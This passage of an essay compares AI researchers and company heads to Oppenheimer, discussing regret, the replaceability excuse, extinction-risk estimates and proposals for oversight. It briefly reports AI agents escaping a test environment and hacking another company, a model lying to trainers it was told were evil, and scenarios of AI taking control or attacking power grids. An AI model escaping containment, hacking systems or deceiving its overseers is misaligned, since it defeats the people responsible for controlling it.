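Oppenheimer said the line on 13 April 1954, the second day of testimony at his security hearing, according to Polenberg's edited transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002). In his judgement, "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Hinton's version, as Metz gives it, stops there, but Oppenheimer's sentence went on to say that the argument over what to do with it comes "only after you have had your technical success".

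The New Yorker printed both halves but said only that Oppenheimer was speaking "of the bomb". He was speaking about two bombs, mainly the hydrogen bomb, and explaining why his opposition to it had weakened. In 1949, when his committee advised against a crash programme, the only known design looked unlikely to work. Early in 1951 Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one. Oppenheimer testified that the committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by then. Three days later he told the hearing that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that".

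He gave the atomic bomb as a second example of the same pattern. He said he did not think anybody had opposed making it, although there had been debates afterwards about what to do with it. That is nearly true, though Rotblat had quietly come to oppose it by the end of 1944.

Oppenheimer's remark is more troubling in context than in Hinton's short version. He had helped write a statement that called the hydrogen bomb a weapon of genocide, and a better design did not answer that objection. He was also defending himself against accusations that he had obstructed the bomb, so he had a reason to stress how readily he had dropped his opposition. His testimony is therefore weak evidence of how scientists in general behave, although people often quote it as a general rule.

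The missing half describes Hinton's career rather well. In the Nobel interview he said he had always thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a long way off. He had believed he could worry about it later and that the problem for the time being was "just to make these more intelligent". He wished he had thought sooner about what would happen next. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, a New Yorker radio interview, he also called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

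### Two kinds of regret

On the day the Nobel Prize was announced, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret. Physics World's *John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton share the 2024 Nobel Prize for Physics* (2024) reports that the first is guilt over doing something you knew you should not have done. The second is regret over something you "would do again in the same circumstance" but that may turn out badly. Hinton said he had only the second kind, because he worried that systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control.

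He repeated this in Stockholm that December. rdnewsnow's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), a Canadian Press story, opens by reporting that he does not regret his work. This is compatible with what Metz reported, despite the apparent contradiction, because Hinton said he would do the same again "in the same circumstances", which include what he believed at the time. That leaves open whether he would do it again knowing what he knows now. His one clear self-criticism was that he should have thought about safety earlier, since superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected.

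Hinton's claim to be free of guilt is more convincing for the danger of machines more intelligent than people, which he seems to have thought were many decades away, than for misuse by states. In 2015 he already expected governments to use AI to terrorise people and believed that intelligence agencies were trying to abuse similar technology, but he carried on because he found the research too attractive to give up. He might reply that he expected others to do wrong with the results but did not think it wrong to continue. Metz reports that he had acted on scruples before, leaving Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money.

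Oppenheimer's regret is harder to classify. He resembles Hinton in his attitude to building the bomb, since he spoke of sin but never said that the physicists should have refused to build it.

Neither of Hinton's kinds of regret fits Oppenheimer's regret about the use of the bomb. In June 1945, Oppenheimer did not think his advice was wrong. But the destruction of Hiroshima was what military use of the bomb meant, not an unlucky side effect. When he later told Cahn that he wished he had pressed for a clearer warning, he was regretting a harm he had foreseen and thought justified. Hinton's worst fear, by contrast, has not come true, and much of what he says about regret is a prediction.

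### The normal excuse

The claim that somebody else would have done it is the replaceability argument. Governments and companies also use it about rival nations, which raises further questions about what a rival would do. The argument excuses Hinton only if someone else was able and willing to do the work at about the same time, with results no less dangerous, and if people are responsible only for the difference they make. That last assumption is doubtful, because a getaway driver is guilty of the robbery even if the gang could easily have found another driver.

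Hinton's account of his field makes the first condition look weak for much of his career. He told the Nobel interviewer that nearly everyone in computer science thought neural networks were nonsense, and that journals basically refused to publish work on them. The host of WNYC Studios' radio interview *Geoffrey Hinton* says the research was "obscure and seemingly fruitless" for a long while. Someone who persists when almost everyone else has given up is harder to replace than most. Hinton also said that he and Terry Sejnowski would not have arrived at the Boltzmann machine, one of their main ideas, without each other.

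By the 2000s more researchers shared Hinton's interest in neural networks. Between 2006 and 2011, according to rdnewsnow, students in his laboratory and in those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were using Boltzmann machines to prepare neural networks for training. The New Yorker's 2015 article attributed the field's sudden progress after 2010 to large collections of data and cheap video-game processors, "without any profound theoretical breakthrough". If that is right, someone would probably have got large neural networks to work without Hinton once the hardware was good enough. It seems likely that he made this happen sooner, though nobody knows by how many years, and much less likely that it would never have happened without him.

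A few years can matter a great deal, though. Suppose dangerous AI arrives earlier with Hinton's work than it would have without it. If people learn how to control it before the earlier date, they are ready in either case, and if they learn after the later date, they are unready in either case. His work makes the difference if they learn between the two dates, which is more likely the further apart the dates are.

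This calculation's weak point is that it treats S as fixed. Some safety research needs advanced systems to study, so bringing those systems forward may bring S forward too. Earlier discovery also brings earlier benefits, such as those in medicine. But these are arguments that speeding up AI did little harm or some good, which is different from claiming that Hinton made no difference.

The history of fission shows how much timing can matter. Enrico Fermi, later a member of Oppenheimer's panel, bombarded uranium with neutrons in Rome in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but he misread the result. Had he understood it, governments, including Hitler's, would have had more than four extra years before the war to think about a bomb. Oppenheimer's decision to move to implosion also affected timing. The United States had only one uranium bomb ready in August 1945, so without implosion it could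 not have dropped a second bomb that month. Another director might have made the same decision, but perhaps not in time.

The excuse is also a problem when many people use it at once. If a hundred researchers could each replace any of the others, each can truthfully say that leaving would change nothing, even though the hundred together could stop the work. In 1939 Szilard tried to avoid this problem by asking the physicists most likely to publish on fission to all withhold their results. Whether one researcher's departure changes anything depends partly on whether others hear about it. Few people at Los Alamos knew why Rotblat had left, whereas the New York Times reported Hinton's resignation.

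Hinton has since become less patient with this kind of reasoning. In November 2026 he discussed Anthropic, a company that warns about AI while building it, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026). He was glad that the company talked about the dangers, but he was not convinced that it should keep building AI in case China did so first. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow everything down.

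### Ten to twenty per cent

By then Hinton was talking less about his past and more about how likely a disaster was. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may work out intermediate goals of its own, some of which could lead it to want to get rid of people. His argument does not depend on anyone using AI as a weapon.

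Jensen Huang attacked the estimate that September on a New York Times podcast. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the processors that most AI companies depend on, and had shared a science prize with Hinton in Vietnam less than two years earlier. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang said the figure was "not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. He also called such predictions hurtful because they might scare young people out of going to college. According to Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, Huang thought Hinton was irresponsible to say such things and pointed to Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists, which had proved wrong.

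Reports of the exchange differ on what the number measures. Scribner describes it as the chance of societal collapse and Dina as the chance of societal destruction, while Constantin takes it to mean extinction. Collapse and extinction are very different outcomes, since many people can survive a collapse.

Huang is right that nobody has calculated the figure. Hinton had already told CNN in August that estimates like his amounted to a "wild guess". Los Alamos physicists could work out from known physics whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but there is no comparable calculation for AI. The lack of a calculation is not evidence that the risk is small, though, and an estimate of 0.1 per cent is also a guess.

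The complaint about Hinton's record is weaker than it looks. He was wrong about radiologists because he expected too much of AI too soon, but he seems to have expected too little in 2015, when he ruled out human-level AI before 2070. That makes him an unreliable forecaster, but not simply an alarmist. His position is also less extreme than his reputation, since he told the Nobel interviewer that anybody who thinks AI will inevitably take over is as crazy as anybody who thinks it will all be fine.

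Hinton replied in a Guardian interview published on 13 October 2026. According to Constantin, he said he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The bus comparison doesn't depend on a precise estimate, because a passenger who thought the chance might be anywhere between 2 and 20 per cent would still stay off. But it assumes that the risk is somewhere in that region, which Huang disputes. Unlike a passenger who can refuse to board, most people also have no say in whether companies build more powerful AI.

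On the same day as the interview, Hinton signed an open letter asking for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack. He had not signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, but he signed the Center for AI Safety's short statement on the risk of extinction at the end of that May.

Despite their quarrel, Huang and Hinton agree on some points. Earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang told the podcast that AI companies should not ship products they cannot control, that the laboratories would have to shut down if they could not contain their experiments, and that he supported outside safety auditors. He considers containment an engineering problem that companies can solve. Hinton doubts that this will be enough once the systems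 are more intelligent than the people containing them.

### Chernobyl as the comparison

Three weeks later, in a second Guardian interview, Hinton said it might be that people "would have been better off never developing it". TechRadar used the remark in the headline of its article, *It might be that we would have been better off*. This goes further than anything he had said in 2024, but it is a hedged judgement about the world and doesn't change his view of his own conduct, since an act he would repeat in the same circumstances can still have made everybody worse off.

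In that interview, Hinton used a reactor accident as his nuclear comparison. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," he said, and he thought this might be enough to make people pay attention. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, explains that he did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He imagined an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes a huge brownout and brings down power grids or the world's financial system for a long time. AI agents might carry out the attack on their own or under human direction. Hinton thought the world could recover, and that leaders other than Donald Trump would then take notice.

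The Chernobyl disaster began on 26 April 1986, when a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The reactor had a dangerous design, its operators had broken their own rules, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for nearly three days. The explosion was an accident, whereas the bomb dropped on Hiroshima worked as its makers intended.

Comparing AI to a nuclear accident instead of the bomb draws attention to different decisions. The disputes of 1945 were about whether to use the bomb and who should decide. After an accident, people ask who knew about the fault, who had the authority to shut the system down, and how quickly anyone told the neighbours. Oppenheimer has no obvious counterpart in an accident. The people who matter are the designers, operators and inspectors, and few people would blame Otto Hahn for Chernobyl because he helped discover fission. Hinton's research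 is more like Hahn's than Oppenheimer's, so the new comparison also makes his own responsibility seem smaller, whether or not he intended that.

Rivals may find it easier to cooperate over accidents than over weapons. The Baruch Plan failed because it required two hostile powers to give up, or never build, a weapon that each wanted. In September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed new conventions on early notice of nuclear accidents and assistance after them. Neither had to give up a weapon. The agreements were modest and created nothing like the international body that Oppenheimer had proposed in 1946.

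Hinton's scenario only partly fits the accident model. If a hostile group tells AI agents to attack a power grid, the agents are weapons and the group is to blame. If the agents attack on their own, the company that built them may have intended no harm, but the agents would still be pursuing a goal, unlike a reactor, which engineers can contain because it does not try to escape. Nolan's worry about responsibility also applies, because a company that calls such an attack an accident may escape blame for releasing a system it knew it could not control.

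Chernobyl is also a poor model for Hinton's greatest fear. He told the Guardian in October that "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance", whereas people could recover and learn from the blackout he described in November. He is hoping, in effect, that a smaller disaster will frighten governments into preventing the larger one. Franck's committee had hoped that demonstrating the bomb in a desert would prepare the way for international control. The world then saw what the bomb did to two cities, but negotiations over international control still failed within a year and a half.

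## Altman, Hassabis and Amodei: company heads and the comparison

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all publicly drawn on the history of the atomic bomb, and journalists have cast some of them as Oppenheimer himself. Hinton's regrets concern research he has finished, but these three still decide what their companies build and when the public gets it, so it matters more which part of the bomb's history they have in mind.

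### Sam Altman and the Manhattan Project

In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk proposing a Manhattan Project for AI with about 50 of the field's best people, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026). Altman then ran the startup funder Y Combinator, and the email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In it Altman doubted that anyone could stop people from developing AI, so he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. This is the replaceability argument, with Google in the place of Nazi Germany. He also suggested that a non-profit could hold the technology for the world while the staff earned as much as people at a successful startup, an arrangement that did not exist at Los Alamos.

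In 2019, days after Microsoft pledged to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, Altman told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the Manhattan Project was a "project on the scale of OpenAI – the level of ambition we aspire to". Metz published the remark in the spring of 2023, according to a news report on the blog newscontroller (2023). ChatGPT had made Altman famous by then, but when he made the remark, the public used almost nothing from OpenAI. The Manhattan Project had cost close to $30 billion in 2019 prices, so Microsoft's money left OpenAI far short of its scale. Altman was describing how large he wanted the company to become, with little reference to the bomb itself.

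In the same conversation he paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying "Technology happens because it is possible", and mentioned that they shared a birthday, 22 April. Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear* also dates the paraphrase to 2019.

Oppenheimer's closest remark to Altman's was about discovery. In his 1986 history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes quotes him as saying that people find the deep things in science because it was possible to find them, not because they are useful. Altman replaced science with technology, which makes the claim much harder to defend. Facts about uranium are the same whoever looks for them, but a technology also needs people to decide that it is worth having, pay for it and build it. German chemists discovered fission, and a bomb was as physically possible in Germany as in the United States, but Germany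 never built one.

In fairness to Altman, Oppenheimer did not always separate discovering something from building it. In a speech at Los Alamos in November 1945, he told his colleagues that they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity", and that a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". This seems to be the speech that newscontroller gives as Altman's source, which it describes as a 1945 speech justifying the bombs as a necessary expansion of human knowledge. But Oppenheimer also used the speech to argue for international control. He thought the discovery was inevitable but still saw a choice about what to do next, and Altman's five or six words leave that choice out. Altman may not have been entirely comfortable with them, since the same report quotes him asking, "Am I doing something good? Or really bad?"

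Altman returned to the subject in 2025. Benzinga reports he said that researchers at OpenAI occasionally feel the same moral weight as the scientists who watched the Trinity test, when they look at what they have created. He then offered the transistor as "a less dramatic example than the atomic bomb". The physicists at Trinity had made a weapon only for the US government, which used it within a month. The transistor was a general-purpose technology, and its owner licensed it to other companies within a few years. If AI is like the transistor, widespread use is the natural outcome and its makers bear much less responsibility.

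The Trinity test is also a late point for scientists to start feeling the seriousness of their work. Researchers who are struck by a model only once it works fit Oppenheimer's remark about technical success coming first. Altman seems drawn to the discovery itself. He keeps a rod of depleted uranium on his desk with a collection of historic inventions. In *Sam Altman Explains Our AI Future*, a magazine profile reposted by Visit Beulah, he waves a Geiger counter over the rod and talks about physicists who made a discovery and unlocked "basically unlimited energy".

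Altman does not call himself Oppenheimer in any of these remarks. Journalists gave him that label, most prominently in New York Magazine's headline *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023). 凤凰网 asserts that he has long likened himself to Oppenheimer, but its main evidence is the email to Musk, which is about the project. It also reports that a Vanity Fair journalist told him at the start of October 2026 that if this was the Manhattan Project, he was Oppenheimer. Altman neither accepted nor rejected the comparison, replying that AI was the collective work of outstanding scientists and engineers, then adding that he did not want to show false modesty.

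A few days later, the columnist Peggy Noonan rejected the comparison for Altman in the Wall Street Journal, under the headline "Sam Altman Is No Oppenheimer". In 凤凰网's summary, she argued that the US government started and supervised the bomb project under the pressure of war, whereas private companies are racing to build AI without adequate public supervision, although they know that it could end in catastrophe. She thought Frankenstein was a better match, though she added that he had not been competing with a neighbouring laboratory for the best stock-market flotation.

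Noonan is right about who was in charge. Her point about the war is weaker, because the fear of a German bomb had passed by the end of 1944 and nearly everyone at Los Alamos kept working. She granted that Altman is good at spotting talent and raising money, but cited a New Yorker investigation from April 2026 in which several engineers questioned his technical knowledge and former board members accused him of misleading them about safety procedures. Oppenheimer was a leading theoretical physicist, so the two men do differ in this respect, and the skills Noonan credits to Altman would have suited Groves's job well.

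She also thought he had been inconsistent about risk. In September he told the United Nations Security Council that the danger of losing control of AI was unacceptable, and in early October he said the world should put up with some bad things, such as hacking and fraud, for the sake of AI's benefits and people's autonomy. These statements are compatible, since someone can accept more fraud and still refuse to risk losing control of AI. But AI agents at OpenAI had already escaped a test environment and hacked another company that year, so it may be hard in practice to tell tolerable harms from intolerable ones.

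### Demis Hassabis in Paris

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google four years later. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In February 2025 he and Amodei gave a joint interview in Paris at the time of an international summit on AI, and the interviewer asked whether they ever worried "about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer". Gee (2026) published a lightly edited transcript in *Letters #314/315*.

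"I worry about those kinds of scenarios all the time," Hassabis answered, adding that this was why he did not sleep very much. He thought there was "a huge amount of responsibility—probably too much—on the people leading this technology", so he and others were calling for new institutions. He had already mentioned CERN, the jointly funded European particle-physics laboratory, as a model for an international collaboration on the last steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of a human. He now added an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor sensible projects and riskier ones. Ideally something like the United Nations would govern AI, he said, but geopolitics made that seem impossible. Until then, his company could only do its best "within our vicinity and influence".

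The question was vague because it could have referred to Oppenheimer's anguish over Hiroshima or to the loss of his clearance and influence. Hassabis took it as a question about responsibility and quickly moved from Oppenheimer's life to the kind of work Oppenheimer did in 1946. Hassabis was also asking for institutions before the dangerous technology existed, which the consultants on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report could not do. His proposal was milder than theirs, though. They wanted an international body to hold a monopoly on every dangerous activity, while the monitoring he proposed would leave Google in control of its own project.

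His later proposals show how he adjusted to the politics. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports on a manifesto he published on 14 July 2026. In it, he calls on the United States to set up a body that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. These powers are more definite than anything he mentioned in Paris, and they would apply to his own company. But the body would start from one country, and the Baruch Plan is a warning about proposals that a rival sees as protecting American superiority.

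In between, Hassabis had stressed how little he could do alone. Fortune (2026) quotes him that April as saying "We're only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. On stage with Amodei again at Davos in January, he said that a slightly slower pace might be better so that society could get things right, but that this would take coordination. He also said that Google DeepMind was getting used to shipping its models into products more quickly. When he ended by saying that he would prefer AGI to take longer, the moderator replied, "But you guys could do something about that."

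The moderator had a point, but a company that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a competitor. Szilard faced the same problem in 1939, when he needed every physicist who might publish on fission to hold back. Hassabis has fewer people to persuade and more to offer them. He can speak to the heads of all the leading Western companies, and he controls one of the things they would have to bargain over.

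Journalists also asked Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a task. Mallaby had interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and talked to about 100 people around him. RealClearBooks reviewed Mallaby's book in *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026), a title that presumably refers to Hassabis. According to the review, Mallaby concludes that competition has swept aside voices, systems and personal commitments about safety. If so, having a person of good character in charge of one laboratory offers limited protection.

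### Dario Amodei and the edge of a knife

After Hassabis answered in Paris, the interviewer asked Amodei whether he was sleeping well. Amodei said he agreed exactly with Hassabis, and that almost every decision he made felt "balanced on the edge of a knife". He said authoritarian countries could win if Anthropic built AI too slowly, but systems might escape control or people might misuse them if it built too fast. "Either way, I'll feel that it was my fault," he said. He thought such decisions were too big for any one person and wanted a governing structure outside the companies.

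Amodei takes the blame before anything has happened, whereas Oppenheimer said afterwards that the decision had never been the scientists'. After a disaster, Amodei could hardly say that he had not seen it coming, which is the defence Hinton relies on. Yet at Davos, when the moderator asked about a chaotic political situation, he answered that Anthropic was "just one company" trying to operate in the environment that existed. He may well believe both that his own choices could tip the balance and that circumstances force most of them, and either belief would give him a reason to continue.

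Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* was popular among Anthropic's staff in 2023. That July, Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times that some of them compared themselves to modern-day Oppenheimers, weighing moral choices about a technology that could alter the course of history.

Rhodes's book does not fit that comparison neatly. It opens with Szilard waiting at a London traffic light in 1933 and gives much attention to Niels Bohr's wartime campaign for shared control. Both men had much less official power than Oppenheimer and thought further ahead. The book also describes capable people joining a race because they feared that worse people would win it, which is close to Anthropic's case for its own existence. The race Rhodes describes continued after the original reason for it had disappeared.

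Amodei's plan for avoiding that outcome depends partly on showing governments the dangers in the laboratory. When the interviewer in Paris wondered whether governments would cooperate before a disaster forced them to, Amodei said he hoped such evidence would persuade them. In 2023, Anthropic tested whether its models could provide information useful for making biological weapons that was not available on Google or in a textbook. It concluded that they were just beginning to provide it, but not yet at a dangerous level. In another experiment, its researchers trained a model to be good and friendly, then told it that the people who had trained it were secretly evil. The model reasoned that it was good and they were evil, and started lying to them.

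Franck's committee had wanted a demonstration for much the same reason in 1945, though a bomb exploding in a desert might not have impressed anyone enough. Amodei's experiments show a machine behaving badly in a situation researchers invented, so a sceptic can always say that it would not happen outside the laboratory. He admitted that the evidence would need to be about ten times stronger, and that stronger evidence might not exist because the risks might turn out not to be real. If experiments could not settle the question, he said, people might have to see the harm in the real world, which would be very bad but better than finding out through a much bigger disaster.

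Amodei's most quoted nuclear comparison came at Davos and was about trade. The moderator explained that the US government was allowing sales of advanced AI chips to China in order to tie Chinese companies to American suppliers. Amodei replied that this might make sense for telecommunications equipment, but that for AI the decision was more like whether to "sell nuclear weapons to North Korea" because Boeing would make some profit. Transcripts of the talk circulated widely, and the World Economic Forum released it as an episode of its podcast.

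In this comparison Nvidia, the leading chip maker, has Boeing's role, and no one corresponds to Oppenheimer. The remark also refers to a later period, when nuclear powers were trying to keep the weapon from spreading. A chip is more like the uranium plant considered by the consultants of 1946, which could serve a power station or a weapon, than like a finished bomb. Most of what companies do with advanced chips is harmless, but some of it may be extremely dangerous. Amodei chose an extreme case to show that profit is not a sufficient justification when the stakes are high enough, and the comparison works for that limited purpose.

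Whether the policy would help depends on how much time it gains and whether the people who are ahead use that time. Amodei told the audience that he would prefer Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years to his own of one or two, but that the United States could not slow down while rivals were building the same thing at a similar speed. Without the chips, he said, China would fall behind and the race would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident we can work out". That confidence is untested, and the United States failed to reach an agreement during its own lead after 1945, even though Franck's committee had been roughly right about how long that lead would last. In September 2026 Amodei did call publicly for a slower pace.

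If selling the chips resembles selling nuclear weapons, Amodei also has to explain why Anthropic sells access to the most capable models built with them. He could answer that Anthropic keeps the model on its own computers and can refuse a customer or withdraw the service, while nobody can recall a chip. That is a decent answer, but it relies on Anthropic noticing misuse in time.

### The salaried director and the company head

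Oppenheimer drew a salary for running Los Alamos, which the University of California managed for the army. He owned no part of the bomb and could not have sold one. Groves controlled the money and the schedule, and could have replaced him. In *Oppenheimer, Inc*, Galloway (2026) asks whether anyone in 1946 would have let Oppenheimer raise money from Sequoia Capital, a venture-capital firm, and "begin selling nukes to the UAE and Procter & Gamble".

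Private companies did help to build the bomb, and the terms they accepted support his point better than the joke does. The chemical company DuPont designed and built the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and left the patents to the government. Its executives remembered that critics had called the firm a merchant of death for its profits in the First World War. Szilard came closest to owning the basic idea, having patented the chain reaction in 1934, but he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

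Amodei told an audience at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had risen from $100 million in 2023 to about $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. He said that better models bring in more money, which an independent company needs to build the next ones. Los Alamos had a deadline but no customers, so Oppenheimer never had to consider whether a six-month delay for safety would send buyers to a rival.

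The word "owner" fits some of the three men better than others. Amodei co-founded Anthropic and holds shares in it. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Hassabis runs a division of Google and answers to its chief executive, so his formal position is the closest to Oppenheimer's. All three have a large say in what to build and when to release it. a16z, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI, observes that in the scene in Nolan's film where Oppenheimer meets Truman, everyone assumes the government will decide how to use the weapon. Altman seems to find the present arrangement odd. According to Fortune (2023), he said that year that something like OpenAI is supposed to be a government project.

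Oppenheimer and Altman both lost their positions, but only Altman was reinstated. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within five days he was back and most of the board was gone. Many leading physicists testified for Oppenheimer in 1954, but their support did not change the outcome. Altman's staff and investors could reverse his dismissal because the work could not easily continue without them, whereas by 1954 the government already had its bombs and a laboratory full of other physicists.

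These company heads therefore do a job that the Manhattan Project divided among several people. They recruit and lead the scientists, as Oppenheimer did. They also raise the money and set the pace, as Groves did, and their decision to release a model somewhat resembles Truman's decision to use the bomb. A company head who calls himself Oppenheimer understates his own power, because Oppenheimer's superiors decided whether to use the bomb, while the company heads currently have few superiors.

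### The president's sole authority

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026), a scholar of nuclear weapons policy, compares the heads of frontier AI companies to a different nuclear figure, the US president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. Gibbons argues that Altman and Amodei are likewise single individuals who make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people.

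According to Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT’s Head Honcho* (2026), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used the same image in 2023 when he said privately that he did not think Altman should be the man with his "finger on the button", and the New Yorker's profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz opens with his doubt. Marcus responded to the profile in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* by asking whether Altman should decide on releases unilaterally. The profile also covers Altman's dealings in the Gulf and the "country plan", which both raised national security concerns, as Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed in an interview.

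Gibbons acknowledges that her comparison has limits. A nuclear launch could kill multitudes within half an hour, while a released model does its harm later and through other people, who might use it to design a biological weapon, attack infrastructure or manipulate a market. She quotes two other experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. She finds the comparison useful mainly because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans polled are uncomfortable with the present rule, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree.

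AI's slower timetable ought to make it the easier problem. A president might have only minutes to decide on a nuclear launch, but a company tests a model for weeks before release, which leaves time for a second person or an outside body to object. The screening that Hassabis proposed would in effect require a second approval. A company can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

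Competition makes AI harder to control than a nuclear launch. If the American president decides not to launch, no other American can, but if Altman holds a model back, another company may release a similar one a few months later. Jacobin argues that the industry will demand scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown", and that the attention to Altman's character is therefore somewhat beside the point. That goes too far, since a few months can matter and the person in charge affects how carefully a company tests its models. Still, requiring a second person's approval at one company would achieve little unless the others required it too.

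A president also has a claim to power that no company head has, because voters elect presidents, Congress can remove them, and their terms end on a known date. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

### Flattery and salesmanship

Noonan's complaint was partly about vanity. The Oppenheimer of the film is a brilliant and tortured man at the centre of history, and a businessman might enjoy the comparison. Other critics suspect salesmanship, because a company that compares its product to the atomic bomb is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) said that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to speak thoughtfully about the future. Marcus thinks Altman tries to change the subject with hype when he is in trouble.

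The charge is strongest against the 2019 remark. Altman had just secured a billion dollars, he compared his company to the most famous scientific project in history, and the comparison committed him to nothing. The charge is weaker as a general theory. The blog post that Ars Technica presented as a typical pitch was cheerful and made AI seem all benefit, so he can evidently sell AI without comparing it to the bomb. Frightening talk can also endanger the person who does it. In April 2026, according to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house and then threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman asked the public to calm the debate, and Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* asked who had inflamed it in the first place.

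The best reply to the charge is that a speaker's motive does not decide whether he is right. Hinton has no model to sell and is more alarmed than any of the three. Journalists also started many of these exchanges, including the one in Paris, where neither Hassabis nor Amodei responded to the flattering half of the question. A sceptical listener can still ask whether the speaker proposes anything against his own interests. Hassabis's watchdog could delay Google's models. Amodei's remark about North Korea was a criticism of chip sales to China, which benefit Nvidia, an Anthropic supplier that had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in the company. But both positions could also benefit the speakers' companies, because large companies cope with regulation better than small ones, and a ban on those sales would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

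Galloway finds it "obnoxious and unhelpful" that AI's founders are suddenly concerned about the danger after becoming billionaires, but their concern is older than that. Hassabis says DeepMind had considered the risks since its start, Altman was asking in 2015 whether anyone could stop AI, and both signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did Amodei. Because they worried early, they have less of an excuse than the physicists who joined Oppenheimer in 1943, who feared a German bomb and saw the first test only three weeks before Hiroshima.

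## Alex Karp and US officials: the bomb project as an example to follow

Nolan took the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" as a question about responsibility. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies, used it to call for AI weapons. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, published in the New York Times four days after the film opened, Karp (2023) argued that American engineers should help their government build such weapons. Since then, President Trump, the secretary of energy and a commission that advises Congress have all presented the Manhattan Project as something for the United States to repeat.

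### Karp's case for AI weapons

Karp begins with Oppenheimer, whom he credits with "a bias toward action and inquiry". He quotes the full remark about technically sweet problems, including the half that Hinton left out, and the line about physicists having known sin, and he mentions that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. None of this affects the argument that follows, and Oppenheimer does not appear in it.

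Karp argues that AI may shape international politics in this century as nuclear arms did in the last. He calls worries about the latest models "not unjustified", since even the people who build them do not know how they work. But he argues that America's adversaries will carry on whatever Americans decide, and that a halt would only put the United States behind. In his view, a country also needs a believable threat of force to negotiate with an adversary, and he expects software to provide that force from now on. He concludes that the engineers who can write this software should write it for their own state, which protects them and made their fortunes possible.

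For the step in his argument about force, Karp relies on Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining under the threat of war. Schelling wrote in the 1960s that the power to hurt gives a state bargaining power, provided the other side expects the harm. This describes the Cold War better than Los Alamos, because Oppenheimer's laboratory built its bomb in secret, and a weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it.

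Karp asked for technical barriers and regulation to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, air traffic control and defence networks, so that the machine "remains subordinate to its creator". This is hard to square with his wish to put more AI into weapons. He could answer that the danger comes from systems that connect themselves without permission, but an army in a hurry may give permission too easily.

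He also disclosed that Palantir had "a stake in this debate", since armed forces already used its software to select targets and plan missions. He considered the company's interests fundamentally aligned with the country's. Palantir sells its software at a profit, unlike DuPont, which built the Hanford works for a fee of one dollar. Karp was recommending that the government buy more of what his company sells, though that doesn't make him wrong.

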